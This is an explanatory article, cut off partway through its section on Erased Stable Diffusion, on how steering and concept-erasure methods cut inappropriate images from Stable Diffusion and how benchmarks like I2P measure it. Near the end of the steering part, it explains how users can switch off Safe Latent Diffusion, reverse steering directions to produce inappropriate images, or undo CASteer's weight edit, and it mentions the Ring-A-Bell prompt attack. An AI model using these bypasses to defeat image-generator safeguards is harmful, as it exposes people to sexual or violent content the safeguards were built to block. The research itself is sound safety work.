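# How well steering and concept erasure remove inappropriate content from text-to-image diffusion models

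## What counts as an inappropriate image and how the rate is measured

Text-to-image diffusion models turn a written prompt into a picture. Much of the research on their safety concerns Stable Diffusion, whose code and weights (the numbers it learned in training) have been public since August 2022. Like similar models, it can produce violent, sexual or hateful pictures, sometimes even when the prompt doesn't call for them. Stable Diffusion comes with a safety checker that withholds finished pictures it flags as inappropriate, but anyone running the model on their own computer can switch the checker off.

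Steering and concept erasure both work inside the model. Steering changes the model's predictions or internal activations while it generates a picture, but leaves the weights as they are. Concept erasure changes the weights so that the model no longer produces a chosen concept. These terms are not used consistently. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept erasure" for both.

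Researchers judge a steering or erasure method by comparing how often the model produces inappropriate images with and without it. Both rates depend on the prompts, the definition of "inappropriate" and the software that counts the images, and studies differ in all three.

### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion 1.4, which many of the studies use, is a latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to reduce computation. An autoencoder compresses each picture into a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and can rebuild the picture from it. The diffusion happens on this grid. With a compression factor of 8, a picture 512 pixels wide becomes a grid 64 cells wide.

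Training starts from the latent z₀ of a real picture and mixes it with random noise ε:

zₜ = √αₜ · z₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

As the step number t rises, αₜ shrinks and the latent zₜ becomes mostly noise. A neural network called a U-Net receives zₜ, the step number and the prompt p, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average squared error ‖ε − ε(zₜ, t, p)‖². To generate an image, the sampler starts with pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a little of the noise the network predicts, typically for around 50 steps. The decoder then turns the clean latent into a picture.

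The prompt enters through a text encoder. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 this is the text half of CLIP, a model from OpenAI that places images and text in one space, so that a photograph of a dog and the words "a dog" land close together. The encoder turns the prompt into a row of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word), and the U-Net reads these through its cross-attention layers. Every position on the image grid supplies a query vector Q, every token supplies a key K and a value V, and the layer computes

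Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The product QKᵀ scores how well each position matches each token. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and each position takes in a mixture of the token values in those proportions. A patch of the grid that matches "blood" strongly will draw mostly on the values for "blood", which is how one word can shape one region of the picture.

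To make the picture follow the prompt more closely, Stable Diffusion uses classifier-free guidance, a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the prompt is missing from a random share of the examples, so one network learns to predict the noise both with a prompt and without. At each step of generation the sampler obtains both predictions and combines them:

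ε̃ = ε(zₜ) + s · [ε(zₜ, p) − ε(zₜ)]

The term in brackets is the direction in which the prompt moves the prediction, and s is the guidance scale. At s = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and a higher s deliberately overshoots it. If, for one cell of the grid, the network predicts 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, then at a scale of 7.5, a common setting, the sampler uses 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. Ho and Salimans write the same formula as (1 + w)·ε(zₜ, p) − w·ε(zₜ), so their w of 6.5 is a scale of 7.5 here. A high scale makes the pictures more alike. The formula also matters for safety because the difference between two predictions is a direction, and a sampler can move away from it as easily as towards it.

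### Why harmless prompts produce harmful pictures

Inappropriate output is usually attributed to the training data. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-2B-en, a collection of more than 2.32 billion English image–caption pairs from the web. The non-profit LAION had marked potentially inappropriate pictures in the larger collection, LAION-5B, but left them in so that users could decide for themselves, and Stable Diffusion's developers kept them. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues looked for the effect by generating 100 pictures for each of 50 countries, using a deliberately vague prompt made of the country's name or nationality followed by the word "body". On average, 35% of the pictures showed explicit nudity, but for "japanese body" the figure was over 75%. The training data has a similar skew. Of the 100 pictures in LAION-2B-en closest to "japanese body", 90% were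 explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the countries.

That is good evidence that the model reproduces associations in its data, but cleaner data may not solve the problem. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 filtered its training data for unsafe pictures, yet when Chen and colleagues ran it on four sets of risky prompts, it produced only about 2% fewer unsafe images than version 1.4.

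Blocking bad words in prompts does little to prevent inappropriate images. Schramowski and colleagues scored prompts with Perspective, a Google tool that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1, and compared the scores with how often each prompt produced inappropriate images. The Spearman correlation was 0.22, where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Only 1.5% of the prompts scored as toxic.

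That low share calls for some caution, because a correlation tends to look weak when nearly all the values lie in a narrow range. But Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with a much wider range. One of their four sets had 500 sentences from the message board 4chan, all with toxicity scores above 0.8. It produced the lowest share of unsafe pictures, 23%. Many of the sentences were opinions that gave the model little to draw. Another set used 30 phrases in a fixed template. Almost half of its prompts were in the harmless band of the toxicity scale, but 76% of its pictures were unsafe.

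### The I2P benchmark

Schramowski and colleagues also built Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a test that later studies often use. It defines inappropriate content as material that could offend, insult or threaten the people who see it, or otherwise make them anxious. The definition comes from a questionnaire that Timnit Gebru and colleagues wrote for people who publish datasets. Within this broad definition, I2P covers seven categories and includes only images of tangible acts. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as inappropriate is subjective and depends on culture and setting; for example, an oil painting of a nude may suit an adult artist but not a four-year-old.

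The prompts come from Lexica, a website that stores Stable Diffusion images and their prompts. The researchers searched it with 26 keywords and phrases (the published list has 25) and took the prompts from up to 250 of the top images for each.

| Category | Number of search terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1 | "hate" |
| Harassment | 4 | "bullying", "mocking" |
| Violence | 4 | "suffering", "humiliation" |
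| Self-harm | 4 | "eating disorder", "suicide" |
| Sexual | 4 | "nudity", "sexual acts" |
| Shocking | 4 | "obscene gestures", "bodily fluids" |
| Illegal activity | 4 | "theft", "vandalism" |

Lexica's search uses CLIP to compare the search term with the stored pictures, not with the text of the prompts. I2P therefore consists of prompts whose pictures already looked like "suffering" or "theft", whatever the prompts said. This probably explains part of the weak link with toxicity. It also makes I2P a hard test for Stable Diffusion in particular, and a poor guide to everyday use. In a study of four models, which its researchers summarise on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute website, clean prompts about ordinary objects produced unsafe pictures 0.5% of the time. Harmful prompts did so about 16% to 51% of the time, depending on the model.

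I2P has 4,703 unique prompts, each in at least one category. The dataset also gives the seed (the number that fixes the starting noise), guidance scale and picture size for each prompt, so that others can generate the same pictures.

The categories differ widely in size. Hate, which has a single search term, is the smallest. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took 200 prompts from each category for training, which left only 47 hate prompts for testing. Hate therefore has about 247 prompts, or 5% of the benchmark, and the other six categories must average at least 743 each. Measured rates are less precise for small categories. With one image per prompt and a true rate of 40%, chance alone can shift the measured rate for hate by about six percentage points in either direction, compared with three and a half points for a category of 743 prompts.

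Papers that test on I2P differ in how many of its prompts they use and how many images they generate per prompt. Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images for each of the 4,703 prompts, while Chen and colleagues generated one. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* uses 647 prompts, with 100 from each category except hate, so the large categories count for less than they do in the full benchmark. *Empty SPACE* (2026) uses only 142 prompts, all related to nudity.

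I2P's categories describe its prompts rather than the pictures generated from them. A rate of 40% for hate means that 40% of the pictures from hate prompts counted as inappropriate for some reason, which could be blood or nudity. Chen and colleagues found the benchmark's labels so inconsistent that they made new ones. Three experts looked at one Stable Diffusion 1.4 picture for each prompt and decided by majority whether it showed nudity, violence or horror. They found nudity in 15.5% of the pictures, violence in 10.1%, horror in 20.7%, and at least one of the three in 41%.

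### What the classifiers detect

Most studies use software to flag inappropriate images because having people check thousands of them is impractical. The standard combination, again from Schramowski and colleagues, is Q16 and NudeNet.

Q16 is a classifier built on CLIP and trained on images that people in the United States had rated from 1 ("immoral/blameworthy") to 5 ("moral/praiseworthy"). Images with an average rating below 2.5 counted as inappropriate. Q16 classifies the whole picture as inappropriate or not, without identifying the kind of harm. The training images included hardly any explicit nudity, and Q16 performs poorly on pornography.

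NudeNet detects body parts in an image and labels each one by type and as covered or exposed. Schramowski and colleagues count only exposed genitalia and do not flag other provocative images.

A picture counts as inappropriate if at least one of the two classifiers flags it. By this measure, 39% of the pictures Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates from I2P prompts are inappropriate. This is close to the experts' 41%, but partly by coincidence, since the experts were not looking for hate symbols or drug use. Accepting a flag from either classifier misses fewer inappropriate pictures than relying on one, but it also includes the false alarms of both, and Q16 is known to flag some unobjectionable pictures.

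Some recent work replaces the pair of classifiers with a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture. *Keep It CALM* (2026) uses one such model, Qwen3-VL, to judge each picture separately for each category. The question about hate covers slurs, supremacist imagery and dehumanizing caricatures, among other things. This approach comes closer to what the category names mean, but its criteria are also broader. The question about sexual content includes lingerie and erotic posing, which the genitalia-only rule for NudeNet would not count. Hate may remain hard to measure with any classifier because, as Chen and colleagues note, a prompt about discrimination can produce a picture that shows only a person.

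### Body parts are not pictures

NudeNet's output can be used to count either the pictures with at least one detection or the total number of detections, since a picture can have several. If ten pictures each show five exposed body parts and a method covers four of the five in every picture, the number of detections falls by 80%, from 50 to 10, but all ten pictures still show an exposed part.

Papers report both the number of pictures with nudity and the number of detections as a percentage reduction from Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced an early erasure method, reports the change in the number of pictures with nudity, for nine kinds of exposed body part. *TEA* (2026) generates the same number of pictures, one for each I2P prompt, but defines its erasure rate as the reduction in detections.

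The choice of which body parts to count matters even more. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts exposed feet, armpits and bellies as nudity whenever NudeNet detects them with at least 60% confidence. In *ScaleErasure* (2026), these parts made up 68% of the 1,042 detections on I2P for the unmodified base model (an autoregressive image generator, not a diffusion model). Armpits accounted for 485 detections, bellies for 195 and feet for 31, while only three were genitalia. A method could score very well on such a count by generating people in clothes that cover these parts, which may be a reasonable goal for an image generator but is different from removing pornography.

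### Rates, reductions and what remains

The inappropriate rate is the share of generated pictures that a classifier or a person labels inappropriate. The residual rate is the inappropriate rate that remains once a removal method is in place. Many papers report neither of these and give the erasure proportion, which Chen and colleagues define as

EP = (N₀ − N) / N₀

where N₀ is the number of unsafe pictures from the original model and N the number after the method. An erasure proportion of 100% means that no unsafe pictures are left. A negative one means that the method made things worse.

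If a model's inappropriate rate falls from 48.9% to 25.58%, it has dropped by 23.3 percentage points. The erasure proportion is that drop divided by the original rate, 23.3 / 48.9, or 48%. With one picture for each I2P prompt, the number of inappropriate pictures would fall from about 2,300 to about 1,200. It would be accurate to say either that the rate was cut by nearly half or that about a quarter of the pictures are still inappropriate.

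The erasure proportion also doesn't show the original rate. A fall from 40% to 20% and a fall from 4% to 2% both give an erasure proportion of 50%, though the first removes ten times as many inappropriate images. The residual rate, shown with the original rate, is therefore more useful when a study provides it.

Schramowski and colleagues also measure the worst case. They estimate the highest percentage of inappropriate images that any one prompt will produce when a user runs 25 prompts and generates several images for each. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 the estimate is 96%, so the user should expect nearly every image from at least one prompt to be inappropriate, although the average is only 39%.

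A model that produced only grey squares would have an inappropriate rate of zero, so researchers also check how a method affects ordinary pictures. The most common measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a group of generated pictures with a group of real ones, using features that an image-recognition network extracts. A lower FID means that the groups are more alike. FID doesn't assess individual pictures, and values from different studies are hard to compare. For example, the medium setting of Schramowski and colleagues' steering method has an FID of 16.90 in their own test and 24.02 in a test by Chen and colleagues, who used fewer pictures.

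The CLIP score measures how similar a picture and its prompt are in CLIP's shared image-text space, and higher is better. Schramowski and colleagues instead report a CLIP distance, where lower is better. The score measures fit to the prompt, not safety. If a prompt asks for gore, leaving it out makes the picture safer but lowers the score. Studies therefore tend to compute the score on harmless captions, usually from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with descriptions.

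Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP to process prompts, I2P's prompts were selected with it, Q16 is built on it, and it is also used to score the results. A blind spot in CLIP could therefore affect several stages of the same experiment. Clipping, which a results table may shorten to "clip", is unrelated to CLIP. It means limiting a number to a range, as some steering methods do with their settings.

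## How steering suppresses a concept while the image is generated

Steering can act on the noise prediction that the U-Net makes at each step, on the activations inside the U-Net, or on the text encoder's output before it reaches the U-Net. The noise prediction is the easiest to steer because this requires only a text description of the unwanted content.

### Negative prompts

A negative prompt is a second text that lists what the picture should leave out. Most image-generation software accepts one, and people often use it simply to get better-looking pictures. With a negative prompt n, classifier-free guidance starts from the prediction for n instead of the prediction without a prompt. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, write the standard rule as

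ε̃ = ε(zₜ, n) + s · [ε(zₜ, p) − ε(zₜ, n)]

In the earlier example, the network predicts 0.20 for a cell without a prompt and 0.30 with the prompt. If it predicts 0.25 with the negative prompt and the guidance scale s is 7.5, the sampler uses 0.25 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.25) = 0.625, which is past the prompt's 0.30 in the direction away from the unwanted content.

The size of that move is s times the gap between the two predictions, so it shrinks as they get closer. If the negative prompt also gives 0.30, the result is 0.30, which is the prediction for the unwanted content. Jain and colleagues call this guidance collapse. A negative prompt therefore has the least effect when the user's prompt is closest to the content it is meant to block. The researchers tested this on prompts from Ring-A-Bell, an attack that searches for prompts that make a model produce blocked content. The gap was smaller for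 these prompts than for ordinary ones throughout generation.

Their remedy, TraSCE, moves the starting point back to the prediction without a prompt:

ε̃ = ε(zₜ) + s · [ε(zₜ, p) − ε(zₜ, n)]

When the two predictions in the bracket agree, the sampler now falls back on 0.20, which doesn't depend on the prompt, so the collapse is harmless. TraSCE also triggers the collapse deliberately, by nudging the latent at each step to bring predictions that are already close even closer. For ordinary prompts, the predictions are far apart, so the nudge is close to zero. Calculating the nudge adds 8.84 seconds per image, according to *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025).

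According to *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024), a negative prompt applied too early can distort the structure of the image. The paper recommends introducing the negative prompt midway through generation.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski and colleagues had other complaints about negative prompts as a safety measure. The pictures always differ a lot from the originals, there is no fine control over the strength, and users lose a tool they need for other purposes. Their own method, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), makes three predictions at each step: one without a prompt, one with the user's prompt p, and one with a text S that describes inappropriate content. It then subtracts a safety term γ inside the guidance formula:

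ε̃ = ε(zₜ) + s · [ε(zₜ, p) − ε(zₜ) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε(zₜ, S) − ε(zₜ)]

The bracket in the second line is the direction in which the unsafe text moves the prediction. The weight μ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much of that direction to subtract. SLD works it out separately for every number in the latent:

μ = min(1, κ · |ε(zₜ, p) − ε(zₜ, S)|) where ε(zₜ, p) − ε(zₜ, S) < λ

μ = 0 elsewhere

Here κ is the safety scale and λ the threshold. (The published formula has "max" where this one has "min", but the accompanying text describes a cap at 1.)

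Suppose the prediction for S in the example cell is 0.32, with κ at 1,000 and λ at 0.01. The prompt's prediction minus the unsafe one is −0.02, which is below the threshold λ. Multiplying its size by κ gives 20, which is capped at 1, so μ is 1 and γ is 0.32 − 0.20 = 0.12. The guided prediction is then 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.12) = 0.05, compared with 0.95 under ordinary guidance. If the prediction for S were 0.22 instead, the difference would be 0.08, which is above the threshold, so SLD would leave the guided prediction at 0.95.

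The threshold is meant to select the parts of the latent where the prompt is heading towards unsafe content, but it does this crudely. The difference is signed, so a cell also qualifies when the prompt's prediction is far below the unsafe one. Where the two predictions are equal, μ is zero and SLD does nothing. A large κ makes this second problem small. With κ at 1,000, μ reaches its cap once the predictions differ by 0.001.

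Two further settings control how the safety term develops over time. During a warm-up of several steps, SLD leaves the prediction alone so that the overall composition can form, and later changes mostly affect details. Momentum strengthens the push wherever it keeps pointing the same way. SLD keeps a running average ν of past safety terms and adds a share m of it to the current one:

γ = μ · [ε(zₜ, S) − ε(zₜ)] + m · ν

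ν(next step) = b · ν + (1 − b) · γ

If the first part of γ stayed constant, γ would settle at 1 / (1 − m) times that value, so momentum can double the correction when m is 0.5. Momentum also builds up during the warm-up, so an image that has already started to show the unwanted concept gets a stronger correction when the warm-up ends.

Schramowski and colleagues offer four combinations of these settings, for processes of around 50 steps:

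| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale κ | Threshold λ | Momentum share m | Momentum memory b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The Weak setting usually removes superficial blood splatters, but severe injuries need a stronger setting. Weak may also cover up a clearly pornographic image but leave a nude in an oil painting unchanged. Medium might add a bikini to a naked figure, while Strong or Max might add something closer to a dress.

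Max works differently from the other three settings. Its threshold of 1 means almost every cell qualifies, and its scale of 5,000 means μ is almost always 1. The two predictions without a prompt then cancel, which leaves ε(zₜ) + s · [ε(zₜ, p) − ε(zₜ, S)]. Apart from the momentum, this is the rule that Jain and colleagues later proposed for negative prompts. This fits Schramowski and colleagues' observation that Max often changes pictures about as much as a negative prompt does.

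The unsafe text S is a list of 20 terms, and SLD uses the whole list for every prompt. At least nine of them, including "suffering", "nudity", "theft" and "vandalism", are also search terms that the same researchers used to collect I2P. Tests on I2P therefore suit SLD, because it steers away from some of the words used to build the benchmark.

### A vector at the bottleneck

In *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) change values inside the U-Net, whereas guidance changes only its output. A U-Net shrinks its grid in stages and then enlarges it. At the smallest stage, the bottleneck, Stable Diffusion 1.4 holds 1,280 numbers for each cell of an 8 × 8 grid. Earlier research had found that adding a particular vector at the bottleneck can change one feature of a picture, for example by making a face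 smile. The difficulty was finding the vector for a given concept without labelled pictures or a separately trained classifier.

Li and colleagues let the diffusion model supply the pictures. To find a vector for "female", they generate pictures from a prompt such as "a photo of a female face". They add noise to these pictures and ask the model to predict it, but with the prompt "a photo of a face" and an extra vector c at the bottleneck. The model's weights are frozen, so training can reduce the error only by adjusting c:

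c* = the c that minimizes the average of ‖ε − ε(zₜ, p⁻, c)‖²

where p⁻ is the shortened prompt. The pictures show women and the prompt no longer mentions them, so c has to supply the missing information. For their gender and race vectors, the researchers used 1,000 pictures and 10,000 training steps per concept. One vector serves for every step of generation.

One steering method suppresses sexual content by learning a vector for its absence. An absence is harder to describe than a concept itself, since "clothed" is only one of many opposites of "sexual". The method therefore generates images with the prompt "a gorgeous person" and the negative prompt "sexual", then trains the vector on those images with only the original prompt. The vector has to reproduce the negative prompt's effect, which makes it an "anti-sexual" vector.

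An "anti-sexual" vector suppressed sexual content better than the simpler method of learning a "sexual" vector and subtracting it. On the 931 sexual prompts in I2P, the original model produced inappropriate images 37.5% of the time, compared with 29.8% with subtraction and 21.7% with the "anti-sexual" vector. The researchers suggest that subtraction pushes the activations in a direction the training never covered, whereas the "anti-sexual" vector was trained for this use. That is plausible, though the comparison covers only one concept.

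To generate a safer picture, the U-Net adds the vector to its bottleneck activations at every step:

h ← h + c

The formula applies the same change whatever the prompt asks for, whether a landscape or a nude. This is a general weakness of fixed vectors. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that linear steering of activations often makes images from harmless prompts worse, and it restricts steering to activations that look unsafe.

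Loss of realism and prompt fidelity also limits how many vectors a model can use at once. Li and colleagues first tried to learn a single vector for "safety" but found it hard to train. They then learned one for each of the seven I2P categories and added them together, starting with those that had worked best on their own. Each addition removed more harmful content but made the images less realistic and less faithful to their prompts. When the combined vector grew large, it tended to pull images away from what the prompt described. Vectors for abstract concepts such as hate, which can take many visual forms, contributed to this problem. The final version keeps only two vectors, "anti-sexual" and "anti-violence", because Li and colleagues reasoned that these may underlie some of the other categories. It has no separate vector for hate or illegal activity, so it depends on their overlap with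 sex and violence.

### Subtracting a direction from cross-attention

A fixed vector has the same strength everywhere, whereas *CASteer* varies the strength with how much of the concept is present. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025) call this method concept erasure, but in its usual form it is steering. It acts on the output of the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the U-Net.

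CASteer starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "A picture of a man" and "A picture of a man, baroque style". The model generates a picture from each prompt. At every cross-attention layer and every step, CASteer records the layer's output for each patch of the picture and averages over the patches. It then averages over all the pairs, subtracts the average without the concept from the average with it, and scales the difference to length 1 to get a steering vector, s (in this part, s no longer stands for the guidance scale). Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to one picture and keeps what pictures with the concept share. CASteer uses 50 pairs for concrete concepts, such as the cartoon dog Snoopy, and 210 for abstract ones, such as nudity. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, CASteer computes a separate vector for each layer at each step.

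When the model generates a new picture, each patch has a cross-attention output c. (This is an activation, unlike Li and colleagues' learned vector.) The dot product ⟨s, c⟩ measures how far c extends along the steering vector, and so how much of the concept the patch contains. In one example, the dot products were high in the patches that formed Snoopy, and low across whole pictures of a real dog or of the cartoon character Pikachu. CASteer subtracts an amount in proportion:

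c_new = c − β⟨s, c⟩s

The effect of β follows from taking the dot product of both sides with s. Because s has length 1, ⟨s, s⟩ = 1 and

⟨s, c_new⟩ = ⟨s, c⟩ − β⟨s, c⟩ = (1 − β)⟨s, c⟩

With β = 1, the output has no component along s. With β = 2, that component is −⟨s, c⟩, which has the same size as the original but the opposite sign. The part of c at right angles to s stays the same in both cases. For example, if s = (1, 0) and c = (3, 4), the output is (0, 4) with β = 1 and (−3, 4) with β = 2.

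The original vector in this example has length 5. Its length drops to 4 with β = 1 but stays at 5 with β = 2, because the operation is then a reflection. Gaintseva and colleagues chose 2 for their main experiments so that the later layers would receive activations of the usual size. Lower values suppressed the concept less. However, with β = 2, a patch that shows no sign of the concept because its component along s is negative ends up with a positive one. An optional clipping rule prevents this by subtracting only from patches with a positive component.

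To remove all seven I2P categories at once, CASteer averages the seven steering vectors into one. This takes little computation but could weaken the effect. If the seven vectors were perpendicular, reflecting along their average would reduce an activation pointing purely along one of them by only two-sevenths in that direction. The real vectors probably overlap, since violence and self-harm may both involve blood, so averaging should weaken the effect less than this. As an alternative, Gaintseva and colleagues describe making the vectors perpendicular and applying them one after another.

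Without clipping, the subtraction is the same linear operation for every prompt, and that makes a shortcut possible. In SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.4, each cross-attention block ends in a plain matrix multiplication. If W is that matrix, then steering with β = 1 amounts to replacing it with

W_new = (I − ssᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix. The altered model runs as fast as the original. It also crosses the line between the two families of methods, because a steering operation has become a change to the weights. The shortcut needs a single vector per layer that works at every step. Gaintseva and colleagues get one from SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of the model that can produce a picture in one step.

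### Sparse autoencoders

CASteer starts with a concept and looks for its direction. A sparse autoencoder works the other way round: it first splits the model's activations into a large stock of directions, called features, and researchers then find the ones that belong to the concept. It is a small network with an encoder and a decoder:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z with one entry per feature. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining entry by that feature's direction and adds the results to get a rebuilt vector x̂. Training makes x̂ as close as possible to x. Since only a few features can be active at a time, each one tends to specialize. In an autoencoder trained on pictures of animals and other objects, for example, some features responded to ears and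 others to paws. Some features may never become active, so training usually includes an extra loss term that brings them into use.

Kim and Ghadiyaram apply the idea to the text encoder. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 they train an autoencoder with 3,072 features on embeddings from the tenth of the encoder's twelve layers, and let 32 features be active at a time. To steer, they encode a phrase C that describes the concept. For nudity it is a list of words such as "naked", "bare" and "topless". They then add the result to the embedding x of the user's prompt:

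x_steered = x + W_dec(λ · z_C)

where z_C is the list of active features for the phrase. A negative λ removes the concept and a positive one strengthens it. (This λ is a steering strength, unlike the threshold in SLD.) Nobody has to pick out features by hand, and a new concept requires only a new phrase. The same autoencoder can also serve any image generator that shares the text encoder.

The amount added depends on C and λ but not on the prompt, so harmless prompts receive it too. For the safety tests, Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the autoencoder on the same I2P prompts they used for evaluation. The training used no labels or images, but the features may still fit those prompts better than new ones.

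In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) place the autoencoder inside the U-Net, after a cross-attention block. They call the method unlearning, although it does not change the diffusion model's weights. They train one autoencoder on all the denoising steps. For nudity, its training data came from 30,000 everyday COCO captions plus the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman".

To find the features for a concept, they score each feature i at each step t:

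score = (share of feature i in the total activation on pictures with the concept) − (its share on pictures without it)

A feature that makes up 6% of the activation on nude pictures and 1% on others scores 0.05. A feature that is equally active on both kinds of picture scores zero, however strong it is. Most features score close to zero, and only a handful score much higher. In a test with 20 kinds of object, a simple classifier could tell the objects apart at most of the steps using two features per object, which is some evidence that the score identifies the right features.

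During generation, the autoencoder breaks down the activation at each position, and SAeUron changes only the chosen features, and only where they are more active than their average over a mixed set of pictures:

f ← γ · m · f

Here f is the current activation of the feature, m is its average on pictures with the concept, and γ is a negative number (not SLD's safety term). With γ = −1 and m = 1.5, an activation of 2 becomes −3. So SAeUron, like CASteer with β = 2, reverses the concept instead of setting it to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation, and the method adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce, so that imperfect reconstruction does not damage the picture. These steps make generation about 2% slower.

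Because each concept involves so few features, an autoencoder may handle many concepts at once, whereas Li and colleagues had to stop at two. Cywiński and Deja blocked 49 of 50 artistic styles together, and a classifier still recognized the remaining style in 96.7% of the pictures meant to show it. But artistic styles have a consistent look, and Cywiński and Deja acknowledge that SAeUron does less well with abstract concepts that have no distinct appearance and with concepts that closely resemble something the model should keep. Hate seems to be an example of the first problem, and a nude in a medical drawing an example of the second.

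Training without labels does not guarantee one feature per concept. According to *SAEmnesia* (2025), a concept in SAeUron can be spread over several features, which makes it more work to remove. *SAEmnesia* labels the concepts during training and ties each to a single feature, and it reports that this cut the search for suitable settings by 96.67%. It also argues that steering only the text encoder, as Kim and Ghadiyaram do, can fail against attacks that exploit deeper parts of the model.

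Sparse autoencoders also work with newer models that have a transformer in place of the U-Net, but the strength needs care. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) blends the autoencoder's output into the original activation:

x_new = x + α(x̂ − x)

For FLUX.1 Dev, the default α is only 0.2, and the code caps it at 1, because stronger steering garbles the pictures. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the default is 0.5.

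### Rewriting the prompt's embedding

Zhang, He and Chen (2024), in *SteerDiff*, also intervene before the U-Net, but only when they detect a problem. A small classifier slides along the prompt's embedding and checks single tokens and short phrases, since "screw you" can be hateful when neither word is on its own. If it flags a phrase with embedding e, a matrix W moves that embedding towards a safe alternative:

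e_steered = η · We + (1 − η) · e

where η, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. Zhang and colleagues learned W from pairs of phrases in which GPT-4 had replaced an unsafe term with a safe one, such as "killed" with "saved".

As that pair suggests, the safe version can reverse the meaning of the prompt. SteerDiff also uses the same matrix for every category, so it can't reduce violence without affecting nudity. More fundamentally, the classifier checks only text. If it flags nothing, as may happen with many I2P prompts, SteerDiff leaves the prompt unchanged.

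### Reliance on the model, and the off switch

All these methods depend on how the model represents the unwanted concept. SLD uses the noise the U-Net predicts for the unsafe text. Li and colleagues train on pictures the model generated, CASteer compares the model's activations, and the autoencoders decompose those activations. SteerDiff relies on the text encoder placing unsafe phrases near one another. If the model's representation of "hate" is narrow or skewed, the steering will be too. Schramowski and colleagues note that the model's representation of inappropriate content may reflect the social groups that dominate its training data.

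They conclude from this that developers shouldn't remove all inappropriate pictures from the training data, because a model that had never seen such material might be unable to steer away from it. Their own results weaken this argument. SLD worked better on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual content out of the training data, than on version 1.4. However, the filtering didn't cover the text encoder's training data, so the model may still have learned enough about the concept to steer away from it.

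A direction that steers images away from a concept can steer them towards it if its sign is reversed. Schramowski and colleagues warn that doing this in SLD would give a model that produces mainly inappropriate images, and Cywiński and Deja say their method could be misused in a similar way.

Turning steering off is even easier. According to Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, the documentation for a public version of SLD, a safety scale below 1 disables the safety guidance, and users can edit the list of unsafe terms. Cywiński and Deja accept that SAeUron is practical only where users have no direct access to the model, such as on a company's own servers, because anyone with the code could easily remove it. Building CASteer into the weights removes the off switch, but users can still get around it. With β = 2, the edit is a reflection, which undoes itself when applied twice, so anyone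 who knows s can restore the original matrix. With β = 1, the edit permanently removes the component from the matrix, but users can still download the unaltered model.

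## How concept erasure changes the model's weights

In concept erasure, the developer changes the model's weights once and releases only the changed version, which generates images in the usual way. The aim is to leave users no separate safeguard to switch off. Some papers call erasure "machine unlearning", which means making a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. The term fits only loosely, because nobody can list all the pictures from which Stable Diffusion learned what nudity looks like. Erasure methods instead start from a description of the concept in words or pictures.

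### Erased Stable Diffusion

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, needs only a word or short phrase, such as "nudity". Its aim is a new model that generates each picture x with probability

P′(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η

where c is the phrase, P(x) is the probability under the original model, and P(c | x) is the probability that c describes the picture. The better c fits a picture, the less likely the picture becomes, and η sets how strong this effect is. Bayes' rule replaces P(c | x) with P(x | c) / P(x), up to a constant. Since a noise prediction corresponds to the slope of the log-probability, the aim then becomes a target for the noise prediction:

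target = ε(zₜ) − η · [ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ)]

This is classifier-free guidance with a minus sign in front of the bracket.

Training uses two copies of the model, which are identical at the start. One stays frozen and the other learns. Each update has four steps:

1. The learning copy starts to generate a picture from the prompt "nudity" and stops partway, at a random step t.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in the unfinished latent twice, with the prompt and without it.
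3. The formula combines these two predictions into the target.
4. Training adjusts the learning copy so that its own prediction for "nudity" moves closer to the target.

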